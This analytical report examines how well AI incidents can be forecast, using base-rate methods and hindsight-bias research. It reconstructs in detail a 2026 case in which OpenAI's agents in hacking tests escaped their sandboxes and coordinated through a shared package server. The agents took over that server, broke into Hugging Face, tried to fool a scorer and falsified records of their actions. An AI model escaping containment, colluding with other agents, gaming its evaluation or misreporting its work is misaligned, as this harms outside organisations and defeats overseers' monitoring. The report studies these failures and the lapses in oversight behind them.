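| May to July 2026 | 148 |

The first two counts come from Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and from Atherton's roundup of February 2026. The jump in the last row is probably too large to be chance, because two periods with the same underlying rate would differ this much only about 2% of the time. But the table counts incidents by when editors added them, and many had happened earlier. According to the spring roundup in the AI Incident Database (2026), an editor had been searching news from Southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. A few weeks of such work can raise the count even if incidents have not become more frequent. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the jump,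 because it added only one to the count.

The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing incidents by all the AI events its monitor detects. In a January talk, OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI events was stable. The OECD later wrote on the monitor's front page that the share had fallen. Dividing by AI events is a sensible correction for the growth of AI news, but it doesn't measure harm per use. Many product launches in a month would lower the share even if every AI system were as dangerous as before.

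The fivefold rise in scheming-related incidents needs the same caution. If people ran three times as many agents, and each odd episode became 1.7 times as likely to be recorded by the Observatory, the count would rise fivefold with no change in how often each agent schemes. More agents scheming would still mean more harm, but the cause of the rise matters for prediction because growth in use, reporting and misbehaviour may each stop at a different time.

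### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to handle these problems, which borrows from the study of disease:

1. Write a question that fixes who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period.
2. Estimate the harm and the exposure separately for two periods, using official records if they exist, then indirect measures, then the judgment of experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, give no estimate.
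3. Compare how fast the two have grown, which shows whether harm per exposure is rising or falling.
4. Put the result in one of four classes, or call it unclassifiable.

If exposure is growing, the trend is "escalating" when harm per exposure rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure is shrinking, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls.

Driverless cars are the best case, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes involving injury or damage rose by a factor of 1.9, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose by a factor of 3.3, from 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the researchers class the trend as mitigating with a probability of 91%.

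The weak point is the 187 million miles, which they extrapolated from figures for Waymo, the largest operator. They assumed that Waymo's share of all driverless miles was the average of 49%, an estimate of that share, and 68%, its share of crash reports. Using a share of crashes to estimate miles is questionable, but the conclusion holds with either figure. A 49% share gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles and a 68% share gives about 7.5, both below 9.4.

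Self-harm is a more doubtful case. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They also estimate that the number handled badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, which means the share handled badly fell from 60% to about 33%. They put only a 59% probability on "mitigating", and much of the estimate depends on applying OpenAI's figures about its own product to every other chatbot.

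Even with a careful method, they could not establish a trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies, the type of incident closest to the July breach. The AI Incident Database had one matching incident in the first year and two in the second, and the OECD monitor had three and then four. Verizon's annual survey of data breaches recorded a fall from 117 to 50 at large financial companies but a rise from 927 to 1,300 across the sector, and it did not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and victims seldom report failed attempts.

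The framework works best when the bias in reporting stays constant. If the press reports one in ten harms in both periods, the count is far too low in each, but the growth factor is correct. If it reports one in ten and then one in five, the count doubles even if the number of harms stays the same. Something like this second case happened in the summer of 2026 with break-ins by laboratories' own agents.

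### When companies started looking

Before mid-July 2026, the public seems to have known of no case in which a laboratory's agents had broken into an outside organisation without being told to. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July changed what other companies looked for and what reporters asked them. Some developers searched their logs, and others confirmed what the press had found. Breaches from April and May came to light at Anthropic and Google, and Meta disclosed one too. OpenAI also found more, and by the end of the month it had discovered multiple cases and widened its internal investigation, according to OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026).

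Anthropic's cases show that disclosure dates can be a misleading guide to when incidents happened. The public learned of five incidents, Anthropic's four known break-ins and the Hugging Face attack, in the third quarter of 2026, and of none in the first half of the year. But at least two of the five happened before May. The first was in January, about six months before anyone outside a laboratory had heard of such an incident.

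Part of the jump therefore comes from closer searching, though probably not all of it. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts found no other case as severe, which would be surprising if such break-ins had been common for years. Earlier models were also much worse at hacking. But we can't tell from these searches how steeply the hazard rose, because nobody has published an equally thorough search for each year or each company. A company that searched less carefully than Anthropic would look safer in any count of incidents.

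Automated collection made incident counts for this period even harder to interpret. The OECD monitor split the July breach into many entries, but its entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* combined separate breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If companies do this, the number of recorded incidents will probably rise again at first, and forecasters should be careful not to read that rise as a sign of growing danger.

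### Events that have never happened

Many warnings concern events with a count of zero, and dividing zero by the number of years gives a base rate of zero, which is plainly too confident after only a few years. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a way round this. If an event has happened in s of the last n years, his rule gives its chance of happening next year as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

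The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. A rule based on the work of the British statistician Harold Jeffreys adds half as much imaginary evidence, which gives (s + ½) / (n + 1).

After three years without the event, Laplace's rule gives 1/5 and the Jeffreys rule gives 0.5/4. If the event then happens in the fourth year, s becomes 1 and n becomes 4:

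| Record | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years without the event | 20% | 12.5% |
| The same, then a year with it | 33% | 30% |
| 10 years without the event | 8% | 4.5% |
| The same, then a year with it | 15% | 12.5% |

The single event more than doubles the Jeffreys figures and brings the two formulas' results close together. It gives little help in choosing between the three-year and ten-year records. After the event, changing the formula moves the three-year forecast by about 3 percentage points, whereas switching to the ten-year record cuts it by about 18 points.

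Neither formula determines when the record should start. For break-ins by AI agents, a forecaster might start in 2023, when programs such as Auto-GPT appeared, or in the mid-2010s. The shorter record is better here, because most years in the longer one contain only systems that could not have hacked a company. At the start of 2026, Laplace's rule applied to the shorter record would have given 20%, close to the hazard of 21% a year that forecasters on Metaculus had implied in November 2025.

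If use of an AI system is growing, it may be better to count runs than years. Laplace's rule also works for single runs. After n runs without the event, it gives the chance of at least one in the next m runs as m / (n + m + 1). Suppose use doubles every year, so that three years without the event contained 1, 2 and 4 million runs and the next will contain 8 million. The chance of an event next year is then 8/15, or 53%, compared with 20% when counting years. After ten years of doubling without the event, the chance is 50%. The starting date hardly affects the result when counting runs, because the coming year will have more runs than all the earlier ones combined.

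The rule also gives inconsistent answers when a forecaster applies it to both a broad event and its parts. Suppose no AI system has caused a blackout anywhere in three years. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of one next year. It also gives 20% for each of fifty countries, since none of them has had one. Both answers can be right only if a blackout in one country always comes with blackouts in the other forty-nine. A more specific event should be less likely, but the formula gives the same 20% to anything that has not happened in three years, however far-fetched.

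A count of zero is also weaker evidence of a low rate when cases can go unreported. If the true yearly chance of a case is 50% and every case becomes public, the probability of three years without a public report is 12.5%. If only 30% of years with a case produce a public report, that probability rises to 61%, so three years without a report are little evidence against the 50% rate. In early July 2026, no break-ins by laboratories' agents had been publicly reported, although at least two had occurred.

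How a forecaster counts the known cases of 2026 matters just as much. Laplace's rule counts 2026 as one year with an event and gives a 33% probability for 2027. Counting five separate incidents and assuming a constant rate gives a 99% probability of at least one more in 2027. But Anthropic's four all happened in tests from one outside partner, so they could count as a single failure, which would leave two failures and a probability of 86%. Anyone who thinks laboratories have fixed the worst faults should go below 86%, but 33% seems too low after a year in which several companies found the same kind of problem.

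### Which claims counts can support

Counts are good evidence about frequent incidents that organisations report consistently. With about 1,000 driverless crashes a year, chance alone would move the total by only about 3%. A forecast for next year then depends mostly on how far the cars will drive and whether they keep getting safer, and forecasters can estimate both.

Frequent incident reports are not enough to establish a trend if reporting is haphazard. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems for generating video, voices or images account for around half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Another deepfake scam this month is easy to predict without a formula. But Mengesha and colleagues judged the trend in deepfake scams unclassifiable, so the counts are much better evidence that such scams will continue than that they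 are becoming more common per attempt.

Counts of severe incidents may be fairly complete, because journalists are likely to notice a dramatic failure with an obvious victim, but they are so small that one case can change the rate greatly. Other industries also record near misses, which are more numerous and can reveal a weakness before anyone is killed. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI. New laws in California and, from 2027, New York will give outsiders limited help, because they cover only the most serious incidents at a few developers and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, do not require the reports to be made public.

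If an event has never happened, the count of past cases is zero, so a forecaster's probability must come from the choice of reference class, the assumption built into the formula, or other evidence, such as tests of what AI systems can do and how often they try to do it. In early 2026, a count of past break-ins could justify a forecast of roughly one in five for the year, but forecasters could not have used it to identify laboratories' own tests as the likely source, because the databases had hardly any incidents from before a system's release.

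Break-ins by laboratories' agents could move into the better-measured group within a few years. Anthropic has already published both the number of break-ins it found and the number of runs it searched, which are needed to calculate a rate. If other developers did the same every quarter, searched equally hard each time and grouped break-ins by when they happened, a forecaster in 2028 could tell whether the hazard was rising. It would still be a mistake to compare those figures with anything from before July 2026.

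## The Hugging Face attack: what could have been foreseen, and by whom

Base rates leave out most of what distinguishes one break-in from another. Investigators have published enough detail about the July breach to reconstruct what evidence existed on each date before the attack and who had seen it.

Most of that detail comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company's account of its own failure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) partly checked that account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying messages and transcripts, and took no payment from the company. But almost everything they studied dated from 7 July or later, and they did not examine how OpenAI had handled the early signs. They also left much of the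 reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and warn that it made mistakes they may not have caught.

### From a spreadsheet task to an attack

The first known attempt to get out happened during training, not in a hacking test. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it required files on Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package server, an internal service from which agents could download software. It failed, but left a file on the server.

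On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note on the server asking others to upload the file. On 13 May, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The same day, an agent that did have permission to use the web searched Hugging Face for the missing file. It used a Hugging Face user's access token, a kind of password, that was already exposed online.

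By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly by using information from the board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model, which could read what earlier models had left on the server. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of the server.

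| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet and failed | No reported reaction |
| 12–13 May | Started the message board; one used a Hugging Face user's token | No reported reaction |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | At about this time, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
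| 26–27 June | Took control of the package server | Investigated an alert and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package server | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and closed the known flaw |
| 7 July | Began a new round of hacking tests | Approved the restart |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, built a new board and found Hugging Face users' credentials | No reported reaction |
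| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported reaction |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests and recognized the link to Hugging Face |

The repairs made in early July failed within hours. The first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the agents soon found a new way to leave notes.

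Early on 11 July, an agent extracted some of Hugging Face's credentials from the company's servers. That afternoon, another agent ran commands on those servers, and in under 13 hours the group had administrator access to several clusters of machines. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined the attack.

The attack then lost most of its strength, apparently by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the damage might have been considerably worse if the runs that ended on 12 July had continued.

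### What OpenAI recorded and what its leaders knew

People at OpenAI saw part of what was happening on three occasions before the attack. In late May, a team noticed the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders found that agents had taken it over.

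Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Some of their own staff had described the board eight days earlier, but that information did not reach the people who needed it to judge whether restarting the tests was safe.

Other evidence was in logs that apparently nobody had read. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from the relevant training runs only after the attack. It found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed systems outside their tasks as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Agents had also become much more likely to share data they were not supposed to. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relays a Reuters account that the company often ran many tests at once, that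 employees struggled to keep up with the data, and that the system running the tests had no monitoring by default.

Some of the activity in May became public even later. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the findings of Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher. He found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for weaknesses, but saw no sign that they had got in. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report mentions the use of a token that day, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further.

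Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called this activity a "clear warning sign". It could have been one if anyone had seen it. The May logs are better evidence that OpenAI monitored its agents badly than that its leaders ignored a known danger.

The leaders did, however, know that some employees were worried about the monitoring. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack because they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and added no security measures. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously. The reported warning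 pointed to the weakness that later kept OpenAI from seeing an attack, though it did not predict a particular one.

OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI's staff to a break-in on their own systems. While investigating it, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to help cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, which was how OpenAI realized on 20 July that both companies were investigating the same incident.

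### How many alerts led to nothing

These signs may stand out only because we know what followed. A large company gets many security alerts, most of which lead to nothing serious, but an investigator who works backwards from the attack will find only the alerts that led to it. An unnamed OpenAI employee told TIME, as quoted by The Decoder, that "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." If models had often escaped without doing harm, another escape in May was weak evidence that a disaster was coming.

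How strongly the alert of 27 June pointed to a serious break-in depends on how many similar alerts had led to nothing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that before the alert a responder put the chance of a serious break-in within a month at 2%, and that such an alert appears before 90% of serious break-ins. If similar alerts also appear in 60% of quiet months, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the chance rises only to 3%. If they appear in 3% of quiet months, the ratio is 30 and the chance rises to 38%. Continuing the run might be defensible at 3% but would be very hard to defend at 38%.

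OpenAI lists the alerts connected with the attack but doesn't say how many others its staff investigated and dismissed, and nobody else seems to have published that number. METR's list of 44 cases, which The Decoder cites, covers incidents rather than alerts. OpenAI has since reviewed millions of runs for misbehaviour, so it could probably make a reasonable estimate.

Even so, noise from hundreds of other alerts is a poor excuse for the decision of 27 June, because the responders did investigate this one. They confirmed that agents were using a forbidden channel but mistakenly judged it harmless. Noise is a better excuse for late May, when a team saw only some of the agents' activity and may have had no reason to think it unusual.

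The number of false alarms also matters less if responding to one is cheap. If stopping a test run costs $100,000 in lost work and a serious break-in costs everyone affected $20 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever more than one in 200 such alerts would otherwise end in a break-in. Staff could then be wrong 99% of the time and still be right to stop. (The figures are invented, and a company that is rushing to release a model may put a far higher price on delay.)

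OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection with hindsight and gave no false-alarm rate. If it published how often the new rule leads to a pause, and how many of those pauses were unnecessary, outsiders could judge how seriously to take an alert like the one on 27 June.

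### What each observer could have predicted

Suppose an outsider followed all the public research, and an informed insider knew everything that any team at OpenAI had noticed. There may have been no such insider, since different teams knew different things. The table gives rough estimates of the probabilities each could have defended on four dates. For the first two events, the probabilities cover the three months after each date, and for the third they cover only July.

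| Date | Observer | An AI system breaks into a computer without orders | A laboratory's agents, under test, hack an outside company without orders | OpenAI's agents, under test, hack Hugging Face in July without orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Outsider | 15% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 1 May | Insider | 30% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 26 May | Outsider | 15% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 26 May | Insider | 80% | 25% | 2% |
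| 27 June | Outsider | 20% | 7% | Under 1% |
| 27 June | Insider | 95% | 40% | 7% |
| 7 July | Outsider | 20% | 7% | Under 1% |
| 7 July | Insider | Known to have happened | 40% | 7% |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and people who know the outcome tend to set them too high.

The outsider's 15% on 1 May starts from the forecasts on Metaculus, which implied a chance of about 5% over three months. AISI had since shown that a model could take over a small company network, which justified a large increase. An outsider could also have described the likely mechanism, because published experiments had shown models cheating at tasks they could not win fairly. OpenAI had reported in 2024 that its model o1, given a hacking exercise that had failed to start, got the answer through a misconfigured part of the test system. An outsider could not have known how often OpenAI's agents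 faced such tasks, or how well the company watched them.

Insiders had only a small advantage on 1 May. They knew that OpenAI ran its hacking tests with safeguards off, and a few knew about the complaints over monitoring, but the agents had so far done almost nothing that anyone had noticed.

By 26 May, the two forecasts should have differed greatly, because the insider knew that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules, and the outsider knew neither. An agent that leaves its sandbox to look for a file hasn't yet attacked anyone, so a 25% chance of an attack on an outside company seems high enough.

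On 27 June, the insider had better reason to worry, because the agents on the message board were now taking a hacking test. They had the skill to attack, no filters to stop them and an apparent route to other systems. The insider could also say that OpenAI's agents would probably be responsible if such an attack happened soon.

The forecast for 7 July is the hardest to judge. OpenAI had fixed the known flaw, removed a password that many agents shared and told the vendor about the problem. A reasonable engineer might have lowered the chance of an outside attack to 10%. But the agents still had the same reason to get out. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be beaten in the intended way, and OpenAI was about to start tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. The risk from so many attempts roughly cancels the benefit of the repairs, so the table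 leaves the figure at 40%.

The last column assumes that, if OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, Hugging Face had a one in four chance of being a victim. A person who had read all the logs could have made a much better estimate. Agents had used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users on 13 and 26 May, and on 26 May they had also asked for access to two restricted sets of test data there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity is connected to the July attack. But that activity still showed where agents went when they lacked something, and it could have justified raising the estimate from one in four to three in four. With that change, a forecast made on 27 June would have put the chance of an attack on Hugging Face in July at about 20%.

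The hypothetical forecaster with only general knowledge in January gave this event a 1 in 2,700 chance. Someone at OpenAI could have made a useful forecast about a named victim several weeks ahead, but only by reading records that no one seems to have examined.

### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Cotra, who works at METR, had expected AI systems to cause serious trouble. When she joined the investigation in late July, she still had five things badly wrong:

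1. She thought a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had started several helpers. In fact, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.
2. She had read that agents left notes for each other, but suspected that reporters had misunderstood something routine. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board in less than a week, and had used several other channels too.
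3. She thought they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. Most wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.
4. She did not expect agents to make sacrifices for one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest.
5. She did not expect them to work so hard at falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, although all the fakes the investigators found were small trials.

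The third surprise is the agents' motive. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code that would prove success on any task. They believed that using it would get them disqualified, because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and check how they had got the code. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to beat this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have had perfect scores simply by submitting the codes. It is hard to see how any forecaster could have predicted a motive based on this mistake.

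OpenAI's report instead describes the motive as finding solutions online. Some agents may well have wanted that, but Wijk and colleagues traced the agents' reasoning in detail and found that many already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts the agents were cheating on a test, so a general forecast of cheating would have been right.

Cotra's first two errors came mainly from a lack of information. The responders of 27 June already knew about the message board, and OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had been active enough to bring down a server. So the scale of the communication should have surprised them less than it surprised her. But they seem to have lacked her sense of how dangerous the communication could become.

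Some of her errors would also matter more to a defender than others. Hugging Face needed much the same protection whether the agents wanted answers or information about a scorer. But a company that prepares for three attackers and faces 700 could be overwhelmed, especially when the attackers share every password they find.

### Three verdicts on the breach

Borah's claim that nobody could have predicted this specific behaviour is right about the details that surprised Cotra, and about outsiders, who had no way to tell that OpenAI's agents were already leaving their sandboxes. But it is wrong about OpenAI from 27 June at the latest, because by then the company's own responders were looking at an early version of the behaviour.

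Forecasting incidents doesn't require a complete list of what an agent might do, just as a hospital can estimate how many patients will fall next year without knowing every way a person can fall. Borah argues that nobody can make such a list for an agent, whereas engineers can for ordinary software because it does the same thing every time. His practical advice is more convincing. He wants companies to use controls outside the model to limit what an agent can do, whatever it may decide to try. Cutting the agents off from any server they shared would have made both the failed attempt of 8 May and the July attack much harder, without anyone having to guess the agents' goals.

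Other critics, including the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and the Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra, blame negligent security. The evidence for negligence was thin on 8 May, when one agent tried to get out and failed, but it grew stronger over the following weeks. By 7 July, OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access, let a suspicious run continue and discovered that its package server had been taken over. It restarted its hacking tests only two days after that discovery.

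In OpenAI's defence, it had put the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, and they escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. Its network controls stopped one agent on 9 July, until the agent found a way round them. But a company that tests expert hackers should expect them to find unknown flaws, since that is part of what it is testing for.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company's safety record, told the New York Times that OpenAI had very bad security and sloppy training practices, as DT Next reports. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused the breach, which supports his criticism of the training. Better security would therefore have dealt with only part of the problem. Kokotajlo added that other AI companies were not much better.

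Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others who had long warned about AI saw the attack as confirmation. Their best evidence is the failed attempt on 8 May, when an agent with a spreadsheet to complete attacked the package server because it could not finish the job any other way. This is close to what the old warnings described, a system that treats a security barrier as one more obstacle to its goal. The July agents are weaker evidence because OpenAI had told them to hack, so sceptics can say they were following orders.

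Those warnings usually present such behaviour as a general result of building capable systems that pursue goals. The May attempt doesn't establish that. The reviews of training suggest that rewards made the behaviour more common, so better training might make it rarer. The timeline supports the warning that such behaviour would occur, but doesn't show how hard it is to prevent.

The second and third verdicts also support each other, because the more convincing the old warnings were, the less excuse OpenAI had for weak security. Anyone who says the attack was obviously coming but was nobody's fault has to explain why the danger did not call for better precautions.

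### Foreseeability in law

Courts have long had to decide how precisely a person must have been able to foresee a harm to be responsible for it. In English and Scottish negligence law, the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but need not have been able to foresee exactly how it happened. Many American courts similarly ask whether the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

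The classic case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The judges held the Post Office responsible even though nobody could have expected the explosion, because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned.

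A year later, England's Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. The cover reacted chemically in the heat, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. If the judges had described the type of harm as "burns from hot liquid", the injured man might have won.

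The result of such a case can therefore depend on how specifically a court describes the harm. Someone suing OpenAI would describe it broadly, as unauthorized access to another company's systems by agents in a hacking test. OpenAI could have foreseen that by 27 June, and arguably by 26 May. The company's lawyers would prefer a narrower description, such as a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents that had organized themselves. The broad description seems closer to courts' usual approach. Most of what surprised Cotra, including the number of agents and their strange motive, concerns the manner of the attack rather than the type of harm.

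The law also doesn't require the harm to be likely. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, about a fire in Sydney Harbour, the judges held in 1966 that a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage if it is easy to remove. The insider's 40% on 27 June would be far more than enough. Even the outsider's 5% on 1 May might be enough if the precaution was cheap, so a company could be careless for doing nothing about an event that a forecaster would have bet against.

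A court could find OpenAI at fault even though its leaders were unaware of the message board. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have known, and they often treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company. OpenAI also could not rely on similar escapes at other laboratories as a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs had none.

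To establish liability, the claimant must show not only that the harm was foreseeable but also that the company owed a duty of care, acted carelessly and thereby caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. Showing such a loss could be difficult after a computer break-in, because many courts limit negligence claims when nobody was hurt and no physical property was damaged. A court would also compare OpenAI's precautions with what was practical at the time, and the missing count of false alarms could matter a good deal to that comparison.

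OpenAI worded its admission carefully, writing that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Straits Times reported this as "should have", which is much closer to an admission of fault. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, expects the news about the two employees to be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit. Marcus is a persistent critic of the company, so this is not a neutral legal opinion. But a written warning to executives would make it hard for OpenAI to say it had no reason to look more closely.

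A company whose agents did something similar now would have an even weaker defence. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot for us and the world". Every large AI developer has now had the chance to read how agents with impossible tasks escaped from a sandbox and broke into another company, so a court would probably expect any of them to have taken precautions against a repeat.

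## How to grade a warning after the event

Everyone now deciding who deserves credit for warning of the July attack knows how it ended, and so will any court that hears a case about it. Experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that knowing the outcome makes an event look more predictable than it was. This mistake is called hindsight bias, and people seldom notice it in themselves.

### What experiments on hindsight found

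The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiment with students in Israel. They read about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, but each group got a different ending, so most of these students read something false. Everyone then estimated, based on the passage, how likely each ending had been.

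*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of the 1975 paper) reports that students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, people who believed an ending had happened rated it as more likely than those who did not know the ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Believing that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

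Telling students to answer as if they did not know the ending hardly helped, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. When others guessed how uninformed students had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This should worry anyone who finds other people's surprise hard to understand. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he struggled to understand the perspective of people who changed their minds because of the July attack. He may well have expected such an attack, but someone who had not could easily feel the same way afterwards.

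Hindsight can also inflate estimates of what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen. If it has doubled the odds behind a 40% estimate for 27 June, the corrected estimate is 25%.

Fischhoff accepted that some of the increase can be justified. Suppose you draw two red and two blue balls from an urn, putting each one back, and then draw a fifth ball, which is blue. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of blue before the fifth draw and 57% after it. The July attack is likewise a good reason to raise your estimate of the hazard, but it is a mistake to claim that you had the higher estimate all along.

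People who believe an event has happened often remember giving it a higher probability than they did. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results, such as a meeting with Mao (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). Later they unexpectedly asked the students to repeat their original answers. For events the students believed had happened, 67% mostly remembered too high a probability after two weeks, and 84% did so after three to six months. Based on lines fitted to typical answers, a student who had originally said 20% would remember saying about 61% if they thought the event had happened, and 20% if they did not.

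People also misremember when they became confident. Roese and Vohs (2012) describe an experiment in which people gave repeated estimates while they watched an event unfold. They later correctly remembered the pattern in which their confidence grew, but placed each step too early. A person who began to worry about AI break-ins in the spring of 2026 could therefore honestly remember having worried in 2025.

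Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator to prevent a $1 million flood. The operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, and 24% of them wanted the operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence at a mock trial held after a flood, and were told to judge the city by what it could have known beforehand. The city was held responsible by 57% of this second group.

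With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. People are also more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap.

Experiments show a moderate hindsight bias on average. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found nearly the same effect, a correlation of 0.17 or about 0.35 standard deviations, though they called it small. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events than for general-knowledge questions.

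Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found hindsight bias both when comparing different people and in people's memories of their own answers. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, yet misremembered their expectations as closer to what had happened. So a surprising event doesn't always look obvious afterwards, but there is good reason to trust a dated text over anyone's recollection, including its author's.

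### Which remedies work

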